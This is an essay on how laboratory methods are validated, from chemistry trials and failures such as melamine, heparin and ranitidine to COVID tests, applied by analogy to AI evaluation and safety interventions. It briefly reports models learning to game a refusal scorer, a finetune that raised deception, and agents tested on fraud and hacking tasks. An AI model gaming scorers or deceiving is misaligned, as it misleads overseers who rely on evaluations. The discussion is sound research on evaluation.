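In a collaborative study, an organizer sends identical portions of the same materials to many laboratories, and each analyzes them by the same written method. *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Collaborative Studies* (Horwitz, 1988) sets out the minimum requirements agreed at an IUPAC workshop. At least eight laboratories must report results on at least five materials. The organizer should preferably send duplicates that analysts can't recognize, or pairs of samples that differ very slightly, so that nobody can adjust a second result to match the first. At least one laboratory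 should have optimized the method beforehand. A proficiency study, in which each laboratory uses its own method, tests the laboratories rather than the method.

The organizer then splits the variation in the results into two parts, using the relation in CIPAC's *Format for the Presentation of the Summary of the Results*, a form for trials of pesticide analysis:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R, the reproducibility standard deviation, combines both. If measurements of a 100 mg tablet have an s_r of 1.0 mg and an s_L of 1.7 mg, then s_R is about 2.0 mg, and two results from different laboratories should agree within 2.8 × s_R, or about 5.5 mg, 95% of the time. A laboratory that only repeated its own measurements would measure about a quarter of the total variance. These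 proportions are typical of food analysis. *The ‘Horwitz ratio’* (2015) examined trials from the 1990s and found that s_R was usually about twice s_r, though the ratio varied widely.

The organizer may exclude laboratories with outlying results, but only by fixed statistical tests and only up to two in nine. The final report must state how many were excluded.

### Horwitz's rule

William Horwitz, who worked at the FDA, studied the results of thousands of these trials and found that the spread between laboratories depends mainly on concentration. IUPAC's *Horwitz equation* gives the rule as

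s = 0.02 × w^0.8495

where w is the share of the sample's mass that the analyte makes up and s is the expected reproducibility standard deviation. For an impurity that makes up 0.1% of a sample, w is 0.001 and s is 0.000057, or 5.7% of the amount present. The relative spread doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold, from 2% for a pure substance to 4% at a concentration of 1% and 8% at 0.01%.

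According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), the rule holds across very different substances and techniques, and trials from the 1920s fit the same curve as trials from the 1990s. It works less well at extremely low concentrations, and nobody has explained the exponent, but chemists still use it as a benchmark. LCGC Europe treats a method as suspect if the observed spread is more than twice the predicted one. A spread far below the prediction is also suspicious, because the laboratories may not have carried out the trial properly.

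AI evaluators have no standard figure for how much results normally differ between laboratories. If two teams measure refusal rates five points apart on the same model, neither can look up whether that difference is normal.

### Uncertainty that laboratories miss

A laboratory usually states an uncertainty with its result. If those uncertainties were right, they would predict how much results differ between laboratories. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) gives an example in which many laboratories measured lead in tuna. Their stated uncertainties implied a standard deviation between laboratories of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, even after discounting outliers. The stated uncertainties therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variance.

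That case is extreme. In a wider comparison cited by the Committee, the reproducibility standard deviation tended to be 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty that chemists calculated by adding up known sources of error. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) found the same tendency in routine analysis and international comparisons.

The Committee gives several reasons why laboratories understate their uncertainty. A chemist measuring pesticide in food can easily calculate the error from the balance and the glassware, but the largest error often comes from pesticide left in the food after extraction, which is hard to quantify. Laboratories that based their uncertainty on repeatability alone were the most likely to make errors much larger than they had stated. Many laboratories also estimate precision on finely ground, well-mixed materials that are easier to analyze than real samples.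 Laboratories face commercial pressure too, since customers may choose whichever one quotes the smallest uncertainty.

### Three institutes test one model

In late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results as a pilot for joint testing.

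One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. The US institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. After sharing their code and logs, the institutes traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to output parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from a reply. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

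The UK stated an uncertainty of 0.6 points and the US 0.5, about what the number of questions alone would produce. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so a score near 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319), or 0.6 points. Singapore's correction was ten times as large, so the stated uncertainties, as with the lead in tuna, covered only the part of the error that was easy to calculate.

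For SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | Score | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 | 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 | Not given |
| US | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 | 0.3 |

These scores may all be correct, because each measures the model with a different prompt. The comparison is closer to a proficiency study than to a collaborative one. But a reader who saw only the scores and their uncertainties would think the UK and US institutes had tested different models.

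### Agents and their judges

The Network's third exercise tested models working as agents. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues give a full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

One half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests on two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Institutes from several countries labeled the agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, as did two judge models. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the judges disagreed with the human labels in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o disagreed with people on only 6% of replies when identifying refusals in a chat.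 A developer who has validated a judge on single replies can't assume it will do as well on an agent's whole sequence of actions.

In one kind of disagreement, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it. In another case, a judge recognized that the agent had started the task but still classified this as an outright refusal.

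Suppose an agent behaves safely in 46% of tasks, the average for the better of the two agents, and a judge is wrong about 23% of all tasks. The judge will report a safety rate of 69% if all its errors are lenient, but the correct 46% if its lenient and strict errors balance. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a developer who relied on them could mistake a change in the judges' bias for a difference in the agent's behavior between languages.

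The human labels weren't a perfect reference either. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. The main results also came from a single run of each agent in each language, so the organizers couldn't estimate how much of the variation would have appeared within one institute.

The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a baseline and then changed one setting at a time, which makes the design closer to a ruggedness test than to a collaborative study. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on its success rate, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no more successes. Higher temperatures reduced the success rate of one model, which was Model E according to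 Seah and colleagues but Model F according to UK AISI's summary. Because the institutes kept the models' names secret, an outsider can't repeat the test to check which is right.

This half did include repeats, with ten attempts at each of 79 benchmark tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. The agents also encountered faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the measured success rates.

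### Guidance from the Network

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. It has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in July 2026 it released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document recommends comparing judge models with human judgments on a representative sample and agreeing on the research plan before collecting data. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and recording the model version, the provider that ran it, the prompts, the code version and every relevant setting. These records would have helped the three institutes find the GSM8K discrepancy sooner.

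As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the test questions to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result, though it adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. A developer with 500 harmful requests would have only 100 to 150 left for the final result, too few to show that harmful compliance had risen by no more than one percentage point.

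However, it mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, so it doesn't cover evaluations of over-refusal. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network says its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

### Comparing interventions

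All of these exercises tested evaluations of an unchanged model. No collaborative study of an intervention appears to exist. In such a study, eight teams would receive the same weights, steering vector and requests, with written instructions for applying the vector and scoring the replies. Each team would measure the change in harmful compliance at least twice.

Comparing each team's results before and after steering would cancel some but not all differences between teams. If steering made the model's answers longer, a team with a low token limit would cut off more of them after steering and report damage that other teams didn't find.

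Individual teams have repeated some published interventions. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested AlphaEdit, an editing method designed so that a correction has exactly zero effect on every fact in a chosen sample. Ordinary methods only keep the effect on other facts close to zero. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after 2,000 edits.

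| Measure | Unedited model | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: gives the new answer | 7.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Generalization: does so when reworded | 10.6 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Specificity: keeps answers about neighboring facts | 89.5 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| Consistency: longer text fits the new fact | 3.6 | 32.4 | 3.4 |

The first three scores matched closely, but the consistency score did not. In the replication, it was no better than the unedited model's. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't find the cause in the published code and left the difference unexplained. They had used that code almost unchanged, so any error in it that affected the first three scores would probably have appeared in both studies.

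Specificity fell by about 20 points in both studies, despite the mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only the sampled facts and depends on the method locating them correctly, so it offers little protection to neighboring facts outside the sample. The original study stopped at 3,000 edits; Suresh and Hariharan made more and found that performance deteriorated after about 5,000. They also tested newer models, where the method's advantage was uneven, and found that large numbers of edits damaged refusal behavior on XSTest, which the original study had not measured.

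Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, also did poorly when *Beyond Update Counts* (2026) retested them against thresholds set in advance. On one standard set of questions, MEMIT installed the new fact in 58% of cases and ROME in 42%, and both exceeded the limit on changes to other answers. ROME had some advantage over MEMIT, but the paper concludes that this did not make ROME safe.

The most widely repeated finetune, training on insecure code, is harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced its effect in GPT-4o, where it raised deception by 23 percentage points. Only two of their 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, which limits how widely the result applies. Their prompts and scoring were new, so the open-model results don't show that the original measurements were wrong.

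Their judge provides another example of variation within and between laboratories. When it scored the same completions again, 94% of the scores were identical, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a second judge's. Repeating the first judge's ratings would have revealed almost none of that disagreement.

Later researchers can account for such results in their own claims. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists outside findings that limit its conclusions, including the two models out of 12. It also cites a study in other settings, where inoculation prompts made two of six models more compliant with explicit requests for the behavior the prompts were meant to prevent.

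No outside team appears to have applied a published steering vector to the same model and repeated the original test. This would take little work for an open model, because the vector is only a list of numbers.

### What developers of closed models can share

Outsiders can't steer or edit a model whose weights they don't have. They can sometimes finetune it through the developer's online service. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with GPT-4o, but they couldn't save copies of the model during training to see when misalignment appeared.

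The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. That argument overlooks government testing, although governments also depend on the companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

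A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders check part of its work.

| What the developer shares | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Replies from before and after the change | Whether the scoring was correct |
| Online access to both versions | Results on new requests, including attacks |
| The training data and a finetuning service | Whether the recipe works again |
| The weights and any steering vector | All of these, plus other strengths and further changes to the weights |

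Sharing replies is the easiest option, but outsiders would see only replies to the requests the developer chose to test. With access to both versions of the model, they could test their own requests, provided the original remains available after the update.

Pinto's paper is a useful example of how to explain what a release allows others to do. His code recalculates every number in the paper from the published data files. Outsiders can only partly rebuild those files because some of the underlying records were too large to publish, and they would have to rerun the models to reproduce the original replies. He identifies the exact model versions and provides a register of all 47 planned designs, but withholds many replies because they came from tests that bypassed refusals.

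*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. For instance, successful jailbreaks could go to the developer and the institutes but not to the public. Evaluators should also withhold a large share of the test questions, because these might otherwise end up in the training data of future models.

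At a minimum, ISED wants every report to give the evaluation's purpose, its methods, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. For an intervention, the developer should add the results for the unmodified model and describe the change, including the steering strength and layer, or the training data and number of runs. The report should also list the versions the developer tried and rejected.

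## Accepted laboratory methods that gave wrong results

A laboratory method can pass validation, enter official use and still mislead its users. In five well-known cases, people discovered the error only when something outside the method contradicted it, such as sick patients, a repeat measurement or a reaction in a tube of pure water. We know of these cases because they went wrong, and nobody can count the undetected errors, so the cases help identify the experiments that were missing but can't be used to estimate how often accepted methods fail.

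### Melamine in milk

Laboratories usually estimate the protein in milk from its nitrogen. In the Kjeldahl method, an analyst measures the total nitrogen and multiplies it by a fixed factor, 6.38 for milk. The result is accurate only if nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine, an industrial chemical used to make laminates and plastics, is 66.6% nitrogen by mass, according to *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Breast Milk*. Each gram of melamine in the milk adds 0.666 × 6.38, or about 4.2, grams to the protein estimate.

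Suppose a kilogram of milk contains 32 grams of protein, and a supplier replaces a fifth of the milk with water. The protein falls to 25.6 grams, but adding 1.5 grams of melamine brings the protein reading back to 32.

Suppliers in China added melamine to milk at milk-collecting stations, and the milk went into infant formula. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) counts 294,000 reported cases, 51,900 children in hospital and six deaths by December 2008, mostly from damage to the kidneys and urinary tract. In one study of powder from children's homes, the median melamine content was 1,900 milligrams per kilogram, enough to raise the protein reading by about 0.8 percentage points.

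The protein test never detected the contamination. Parents were complaining to Sanlu, the main manufacturer, by December 2007. The company found melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August. This delay was a failure of conduct, separate from the weakness of the test, which was already public. In 2007, pets in the United States had suffered kidney failure after someone added melamine to a pet food ingredient, and South Korea had a similar outbreak in 2004.

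The missing experiment was to add a nitrogen-rich non-protein substance to milk and see whether the protein reading rose. Laboratories could also correct for such substances. *Salt Equilibria and Protein Glycation in Young Child Formula* describes the standard procedure, in which the analyst precipitates the protein with acid and measures the nitrogen left in the liquid.

Many countries responded by testing for melamine directly, most commonly with limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 in other foods. Other adulterants, such as urea, can still inflate the protein result. The new tests also needed validation for each kind of food. *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* reports that an extraction that worked well on dried milk failed on rice and pea protein, where analysts could not reliably detect melamine they had added themselves.

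A developer whose scorer counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance should test it on replies that contain neither a refusal nor any help. A model trained against the scorer can learn to produce such replies even if no one intends to cheat.

### Contaminated heparin

Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it mainly from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States, many of them on dialysis, had sudden reactions to it, including severe drops in blood pressure. Some died, though it was often hard to establish whether heparin was the cause.

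Investigators traced the reactions to oversulfated chondroitin sulfate in heparin from China. Chondroitin sulfate is a cheap substance from animal cartilage, and adding more sulfate groups makes it chemically similar to heparin. The official US potency test measured how well a sample kept sheep plasma from clotting. The contaminant also slows clotting, so diluted heparin could still pass. The official identity tests also did not distinguish the two substances.

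Chemists identified the contaminant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the structure of molecules, and with electrophoresis, which separates them by how they move in an electric field. The US Pharmacopeia added both methods to its heparin standard in 2008. In 2009, it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's effect on specific clotting factors.

Validation should have included mixing heparin with similar sulfated sugars and analyzing the mixtures by a method that did not depend on clotting. ICH's specificity tests require close relatives of the analyte, but a company that considered only impurities from normal manufacture and decay would have had no reason to include the contaminant.

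For a model that has supposedly unlearned a dangerous subject, a comparable test is one that doesn't rely on the model's ordinary answers, such as measuring how quickly further training brings the knowledge back. This gives only indirect evidence, whereas the chemists could identify the contaminant by its structure.

### Ranitidine and the heated sample

In September 2019, Valisure, an online pharmacy with its own laboratory, asked the FDA to have the stomach acid drug ranitidine, best known as Zantac, recalled. Valisure had found between 2.4 and 3.3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in every 150 mg tablet it tested (Valisure, 2019). The FDA's acceptable daily intake for NDMA is 96 nanograms.

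Valisure used a method that the FDA recommended for finding NDMA in certain blood pressure drugs. The method heats the sample to 130°C for 15 minutes and analyzes the vapor. Most drugs tolerate this, but the ranitidine molecule contains both chemical groups that combine to form NDMA. Heating the tablets created most of the NDMA that the instrument measured.

Valisure suspected as much and developed a second method that heated samples only to 37°C. The new method found no NDMA in a tablet alone or in simulated stomach fluid, but it found 23,600 nanograms or more when the fluid contained high concentrations of nitrite, which is found in processed meat. The lower temperature removed one problem, but the method's detection limit was 100 nanograms, slightly above the acceptable daily intake. A result of "not detected" therefore could not show that a tablet was safe.

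The FDA had validated an alternative method by 13 September, four days after the date of Valisure's petition. The method, described in *Liquid Chromatography-High Resolution Mass Spectrometry (LC-HRMS) Method for the Determination of NDMA* (FDA, 2019), separates NDMA from ranitidine in a liquid at 30°C. On 2 October, the FDA announced that its method for blood pressure drugs was unsuitable for ranitidine. In a letter, the FDA (2020) wrote that some methods "themselves created the impurity that was being tested".

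With the unheated methods, the FDA found between 0.013 and 2.97 parts per million in about 180 samples. The highest level amounts to roughly 450 nanograms in a 150 mg tablet, less than 1/5,000 of Valisure's lowest result. Valisure's figures were wrong by a factor of thousands, but 46 samples still exceeded the limit of 0.32 parts per million, or 96 nanograms in a daily dose of 300 mg.

The FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine in April 2020 for a different reason. Its tests showed that NDMA could build up in stored tablets. In one batch, the level rose over five months at room temperature. Under standard accelerated conditions of heat and humidity, every product had elevated levels after two weeks. Many samples were still acceptable when tested, but the FDA did not know how long, or in what conditions, consumers' tablets had been stored. It was no longer confident that any product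 would stay within the limit until its expiry date.

Tests of whether ranitidine forms NDMA in the body could also mislead. *A bioanalytical method for N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in human samples following ranitidine* reports that earlier methods had not dealt with NDMA that might form in blood or urine after collection, and that a human study suggesting the drug converts to NDMA in the body had been retracted by its authors. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* reports that the FDA developed a new method and ran a controlled trial, which found no increase in NDMA in participants' blood or urine.

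In November 2025, the FDA (2025) approved reformulated ranitidine tablets. Patients must keep them dry in the original bottle and discard any tablets left 90 days after opening it.

Valisure should have analyzed the same ranitidine at several temperatures before relying on any result from the heated method. It had established how little NDMA the method could detect, but not whether the drug would stay intact during the test. A developer can run the unmodified model with and without the evaluation's own additions, such as a role-play prompt or the opening words of a reply, to see whether they produce the behavior. But users may send such prompts too, whereas patients don't heat their tablets to 130°C.

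### Prepared samples and real ones

Analysts validate methods for measuring drugs in blood by testing them on spiked samples, which are drug-free blood with a known amount of the drug added. But the blood of a person or animal that has taken the drug may behave differently. *Customisation and validation of a low-volume plasma renin activity immunoassay* lists possible causes: the drug may bind to proteins differently, its breakdown products may turn back into the original drug, and other medicines may interfere.

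Regulators therefore require incurred sample reanalysis, which means repeating the measurement on samples from subjects who have received the drug. According to *Simultaneous Determination of Atorvastatin and Aspirin in Human Plasma by LC–MS/MS*, the FDA introduced the requirement at one of the Crystal City meetings, a series of workshops on measuring drugs in biological samples. It is now part of the final version of ICH's M10, *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022).

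The laboratory measures some of the study samples a second time, in a separate run. A common rule is to repeat 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, so a trial with 3,000 samples needs 200 repeats. For each pair of results, the laboratory calculates

difference (%) = (repeat − original) / mean of the two × 100

At least two-thirds of the differences must lie within ±20% for methods based on chromatography, or ±30% for methods based on antibodies. If the first result is 100 and the second is 125, the difference is 25 divided by their mean of 112.5, or 22%, which is outside the chromatography limit. Dividing by the mean treats both results equally. If the original result were the divisor, a rise from 80 to 100 would count as 25%, but a fall from 100 to 80 as only 20%.

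The rule allows considerable scatter. If single measurements vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15%, the difference between two has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or 21%, and about 65% of pairs agree within the limit, which puts the method on the borderline of passing. The test also can't detect an error that occurs in both measurements, such as missing half the drug in real blood.

### The rat and dog studies

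*Strategies for Developing Sensitive and Automated LC-MS/MS Assays of a Pharmaceutical Compound* (Xu, Polzin and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that passed on spiked samples but failed on real ones. The team, at Abbott Laboratories, measured an experimental drug, Compound A, and its active metabolite in whole blood. The analyst had to break open the blood cells with a lysing solution, remove the proteins and then measure what remained.

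The method worked very well on spiked blood, so Abbott used it in two four-week toxicity studies, one in rats and one in dogs. The laboratory then retested 24 samples from each study and required at least 16 of the 24 repeats to be within 20% of the original result.

| Study and procedure | Compound A: repeats within 20% | Metabolite: repeats within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, original procedure | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
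| Dogs, original procedure | 14 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Dogs, revised procedure | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Xu and colleagues first suspected poor mixing because dog blood is thick and each sample was fairly large (about 1 milliliter). They mixed every tube individually and transferred the blood by hand instead of by robot. The results improved but still failed.

They then examined the lysing solution, which was 80% methanol. That much methanol may have made proteins solidify before the cells had fully opened, trapping some of the drug. They reduced the methanol to 30% and fixed the mixing time at ten minutes. All 48 repeats then passed for both substances, and passed again when the robot did the transfers. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers changed the solution and the mixing time together, so the result doesn't prove which change mattered.

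The rat study met the pass mark even though five of the 24 repeats for Compound A were more than 20% off, one of them by 41%. The laboratory later applied the revised procedure to rat blood as well. A method can also pass by luck when there are few repeats. If only half of its pairs agree in the long run, it will still reach the pass mark of 16 out of 24 about 8% of the time.

A similar failure occurred with a test for busulfan, a drug given to children before stem cell transplants. In *Development and Validation of a Novel LC-MS/MS Method for a TDM-Guided Personalization*, repeated measurements of prepared samples varied by less than 15%, but repeated measurements of patients' samples varied by 10% to 40%. The researchers fixed this by using more organic solvent to remove the proteins, whereas Abbott had fixed its problem by using less when opening the cells. Neither laboratory could have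 relied on the other's solution without testing it on its own samples.

In both cases, the chemists should have repeated measurements on samples from dosed subjects before using the method to produce study results. For an intervention, people or a different judge model should rescore a random share of the changed model's replies to real users. A chemist's second extraction can expose an unstable step, but the original judge may repeat its mistakes exactly.

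Benchmark prompts are also like spiked samples, because the developer knows which ones are harmful but they may lack the ambiguity of real requests.

### The CDC's first COVID-19 test

On 5 February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending COVID-19 test kits to state public health laboratories. The test used PCR, which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of genetic material. Short strands called primers mark where copying begins, and another strand, the probe, gives off light as copying proceeds. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3.

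Within days, several laboratories reported light from their negative controls, which contained water and no virus. Under the instructions, laboratories could accept a result only if the controls behaved as expected, so the fault mainly obstructed testing rather than causing healthy people to be told they were infected.

*Analysis of the initial lot* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the CDC's internal investigation, which compared reagents from the distributed kit with a batch the CDC had used for its own validation and, for N3, with a commercial version. The table shows how often water produced a signal.

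| Reagents | N1 | N3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC validation batch | 0% | 0.5–2% |
| Distributed kit | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial version | Not tested | 0.5–2% |

The two faults had different causes. The N1 reagents contained a synthetic copy of the viral sequence. The researchers identified it by four deliberate differences from the real virus, which matched a template that the CDC had made at about the same time. The laboratory that checked the quality of the bulk reagents had that template, so the contamination probably happened during the check. The validation batch was clean, so testing it could not have revealed the contamination.

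N3 had a design flaw that meant its probe and one of its primers could stick to each other. Copying the joined strands produced light even without any virus. When the investigators ran standard design software, it predicted this binding, with an energy beyond their threshold for a problematic design.

The 97% figure may not describe what the state laboratories saw in February 2020, because the investigators tested kits about one month and 21 months after manufacture and found that false signals became more frequent with age. Lee and colleagues think storing the N3 reagents together in one tube may have made the problem worse, which could explain why early tests with fresh, separate reagents looked much better.

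The flaw was also easy to miss in a small validation study. If 0.5% to 2% of water samples give a false signal, a laboratory that tests 20 of them will see none 67% to 90% of the time. The CDC's own account of the test, *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel for Detection of Severe Acute*, called all three parts "both sensitive and specific". It also supported removing N3, since using only N1 and N2 gave the same positive and negative results for 2,437 specimens.

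For its next test, which detected both influenza and COVID-19, the CDC had experts outside the design team review the plans and evaluate the test. Three public health laboratories tried it before the CDC finalized the design.

The missing experiment was to have laboratories that had not helped make the kits run many water samples with finished kits, including kits that had been stored. For an intervention, the equivalent is to have an outside team install the exact release and run a large set of requests for which the correct behavior is known. But copied weights don't age or pick up contamination as reagents do, so faults are more likely to come from the software and settings around them.

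Users also found the fault in the CDC kit more quickly than in the other cases. Every laboratory had a control that should have given no signal, and could see without special expertise that it had failed. A developer who publishes a steering vector could include a few hundred requests with the refusal rates expected at zero strength and at the recommended strength. A user who applied the vector at the wrong layer or with the wrong chat template would then have a good chance of noticing before relying on it.

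## Self-validation, retesting and known test samples in regulated laboratories

In late February 2020, while the CDC's faulty kit was holding up COVID-19 testing, several groups of laboratories asked the FDA to let them use their own tests on patients without waiting for authorization. The FDA agreed within days. Many of the problems that followed came from how the tests were checked. Even a sound method can give misleading results if only its maker has validated it, or if the laboratory can repeat a failed test until it passes.

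### Tests used on the maker's own validation

The FDA normally authorized each COVID-19 test before anyone could use it. Under a policy issued on 29 February 2020, a qualified laboratory could start testing patients once it had validated its own test and notified the FDA. The laboratory then had 15 business days to submit its data. The policy covered molecular tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. Shuren and Stenzel (2020), two FDA officials, wrote in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* that the policy put laboratories "on the honor system".

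When the FDA analyzed 125 requests from laboratories, it found problems with the design or validation of 82 tests, or 66%. It refused several of them, but in most cases it helped the laboratory correct the problem and let testing continue. The article doesn't report how many of the 82 tests had given patients wrong results.

On 16 March, the FDA also allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without first submitting their data. According to the trade magazine MD+DI (2021), 37 of these tests were on the market by the end of March, and a month later there were about 164. By 1 February 2021, the FDA had removed 225 from the list on its website. Some of these may have been accurate but removed because the company missed a deadline for submitting data, which the FDA introduced in a later policy.

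Others were very poor. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests advertised as 97% specific, in the diagnostic sense. Their actual specificity was close to 20%, so about 80 of every 100 people without antibodies would have tested positive. West and colleagues add that appearing on the FDA's website made unreviewed tests look legitimate.

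The FDA had reasons for taking the risk. Shah and Shuren point out in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that antibody tests were not meant to diagnose current infections, and that early tests helped researchers estimate how far the virus had spread. The FDA also intended the tests only for certified laboratories with suitable expertise, several of which validated the commercial tests themselves before using them.

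FDA officials Shuren and Stenzel later acknowledged that the policy on molecular tests had let several poor tests into use, but said it had also made tests available earlier. They called the antibody policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed antibody tests on the market without review.

The argument from urgency rarely applies to a finetune against over-refusal, since users can tolerate unnecessary refusals for a few more weeks. It is stronger for an intervention that blocks a jailbreak attackers are already using. In that case, a developer could reasonably release the change first and have someone else validate it by a set deadline.

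### Reviewing data and running the test

On 4 May 2020, the FDA tightened its policy on antibody tests. Companies had to submit their validation data within ten business days. A test had to detect at least 90% of positive samples (sensitivity) and correctly identify at least 95% of negative samples (specificity). The company had to use at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples.

Thirty samples are too few to reliably rule out a weak test. A test that detects only 80% of positive samples in the long run still has a 12% chance of meeting the standard by detecting at least 27 of the 30.

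The National Cancer Institute also began testing the products itself. One of them, made by Chembio, was among the first antibody tests the FDA authorized. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) reports that the FDA reviewed the company's data together with the institute's and found more false results than the label indicated. The FDA then revoked the authorization. An outside reviewer who only reads the developer's data can catch a bad analysis or a missing experiment, but may not notice that the developer's samples were too easy.

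For molecular tests, the FDA sent manufacturers a panel of samples without revealing which ones contained the virus. Similarly, an independent body could keep a set of harmful and harmless requests that developers never see, and run them on the model before and after a behavior intervention.

### The dispute over laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and uses. Outside emergencies, the FDA has generally not reviewed these tests. Some laboratories argue that the tests are part of the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. The FDA has argued that the tests are medical devices under a 1976 law, and that they have become much more complex since then.

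In August 2020, the health department barred the FDA, which it oversees, from requiring prior review of these tests unless it issued a formal rule. The department called such requirements "duplicative". Pew Charitable Trusts opposed the decision and cited the 82 flawed requests as evidence that review was necessary. That evidence is less persuasive for ordinary times, since laboratories developed the COVID-19 tests in a hurry and the FDA at first let them use spiked samples because samples from infected patients were scarce.

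The department reversed its decision in 2021, and in 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in regulation of laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025. It held that these tests are professional services and that the law on medical devices does not cover them. The court ruled on the FDA's authority to regulate the tests and did not assess how well laboratories validate them.

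A developer that steers its own model and offers it only through its own service is in a similar position to these laboratories. It controls the conditions of use and can correct a mistake for every user at once, which the publisher of a steering vector can't do. The case for outside validation before release is therefore stronger for a published vector, though a private service with many users can also do a lot of harm.

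### The FBI's anthrax tests

Having someone else commission the validation doesn't help much if they ask for too little. In 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI hired four contractors to develop genetic tests for four mutations found in the spores, then used the tests to look for the same mutations in samples collected from laboratories that held this strain of anthrax.

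GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the contractors had validated the tests. The FBI had set only minimal requirements and left most of the development to the contractors, so their procedures differed. One contractor skipped verification, the developer's check of a test's performance before formal validation. All the tests met the FBI's requirements, and none missed a mutation present at or above the test's detection limit.

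In 2007, with about three-quarters of the collection screened, the contractors ran a more realistic experiment. They tested 30 samples from the flask that the FBI had identified as the source of the spores. These samples should have contained all four mutations, and the people preparing them followed the same procedure as for the collection. There were two tests for the mutation called D.

| Test | Samples in which it missed the mutation | Share missed |
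|---|---|---|
| A1 | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| A3 | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| D-1 | 7 of 30 | 23% |
| D-2 | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| E | 0 of 30 | 0% |

These counts include inconclusive results. The FBI's final analysis used the tests for four mutations, A1, A3, D-2 and E. If the tests' errors were independent, a sample from the right flask would test positive for all four only about 44% of the time.

The A1 test had detected the mutation in all six known positive samples during its validation. With a 43% chance of missing each one, it would have detected all six only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The mutation was probably harder to detect in the more realistic samples.

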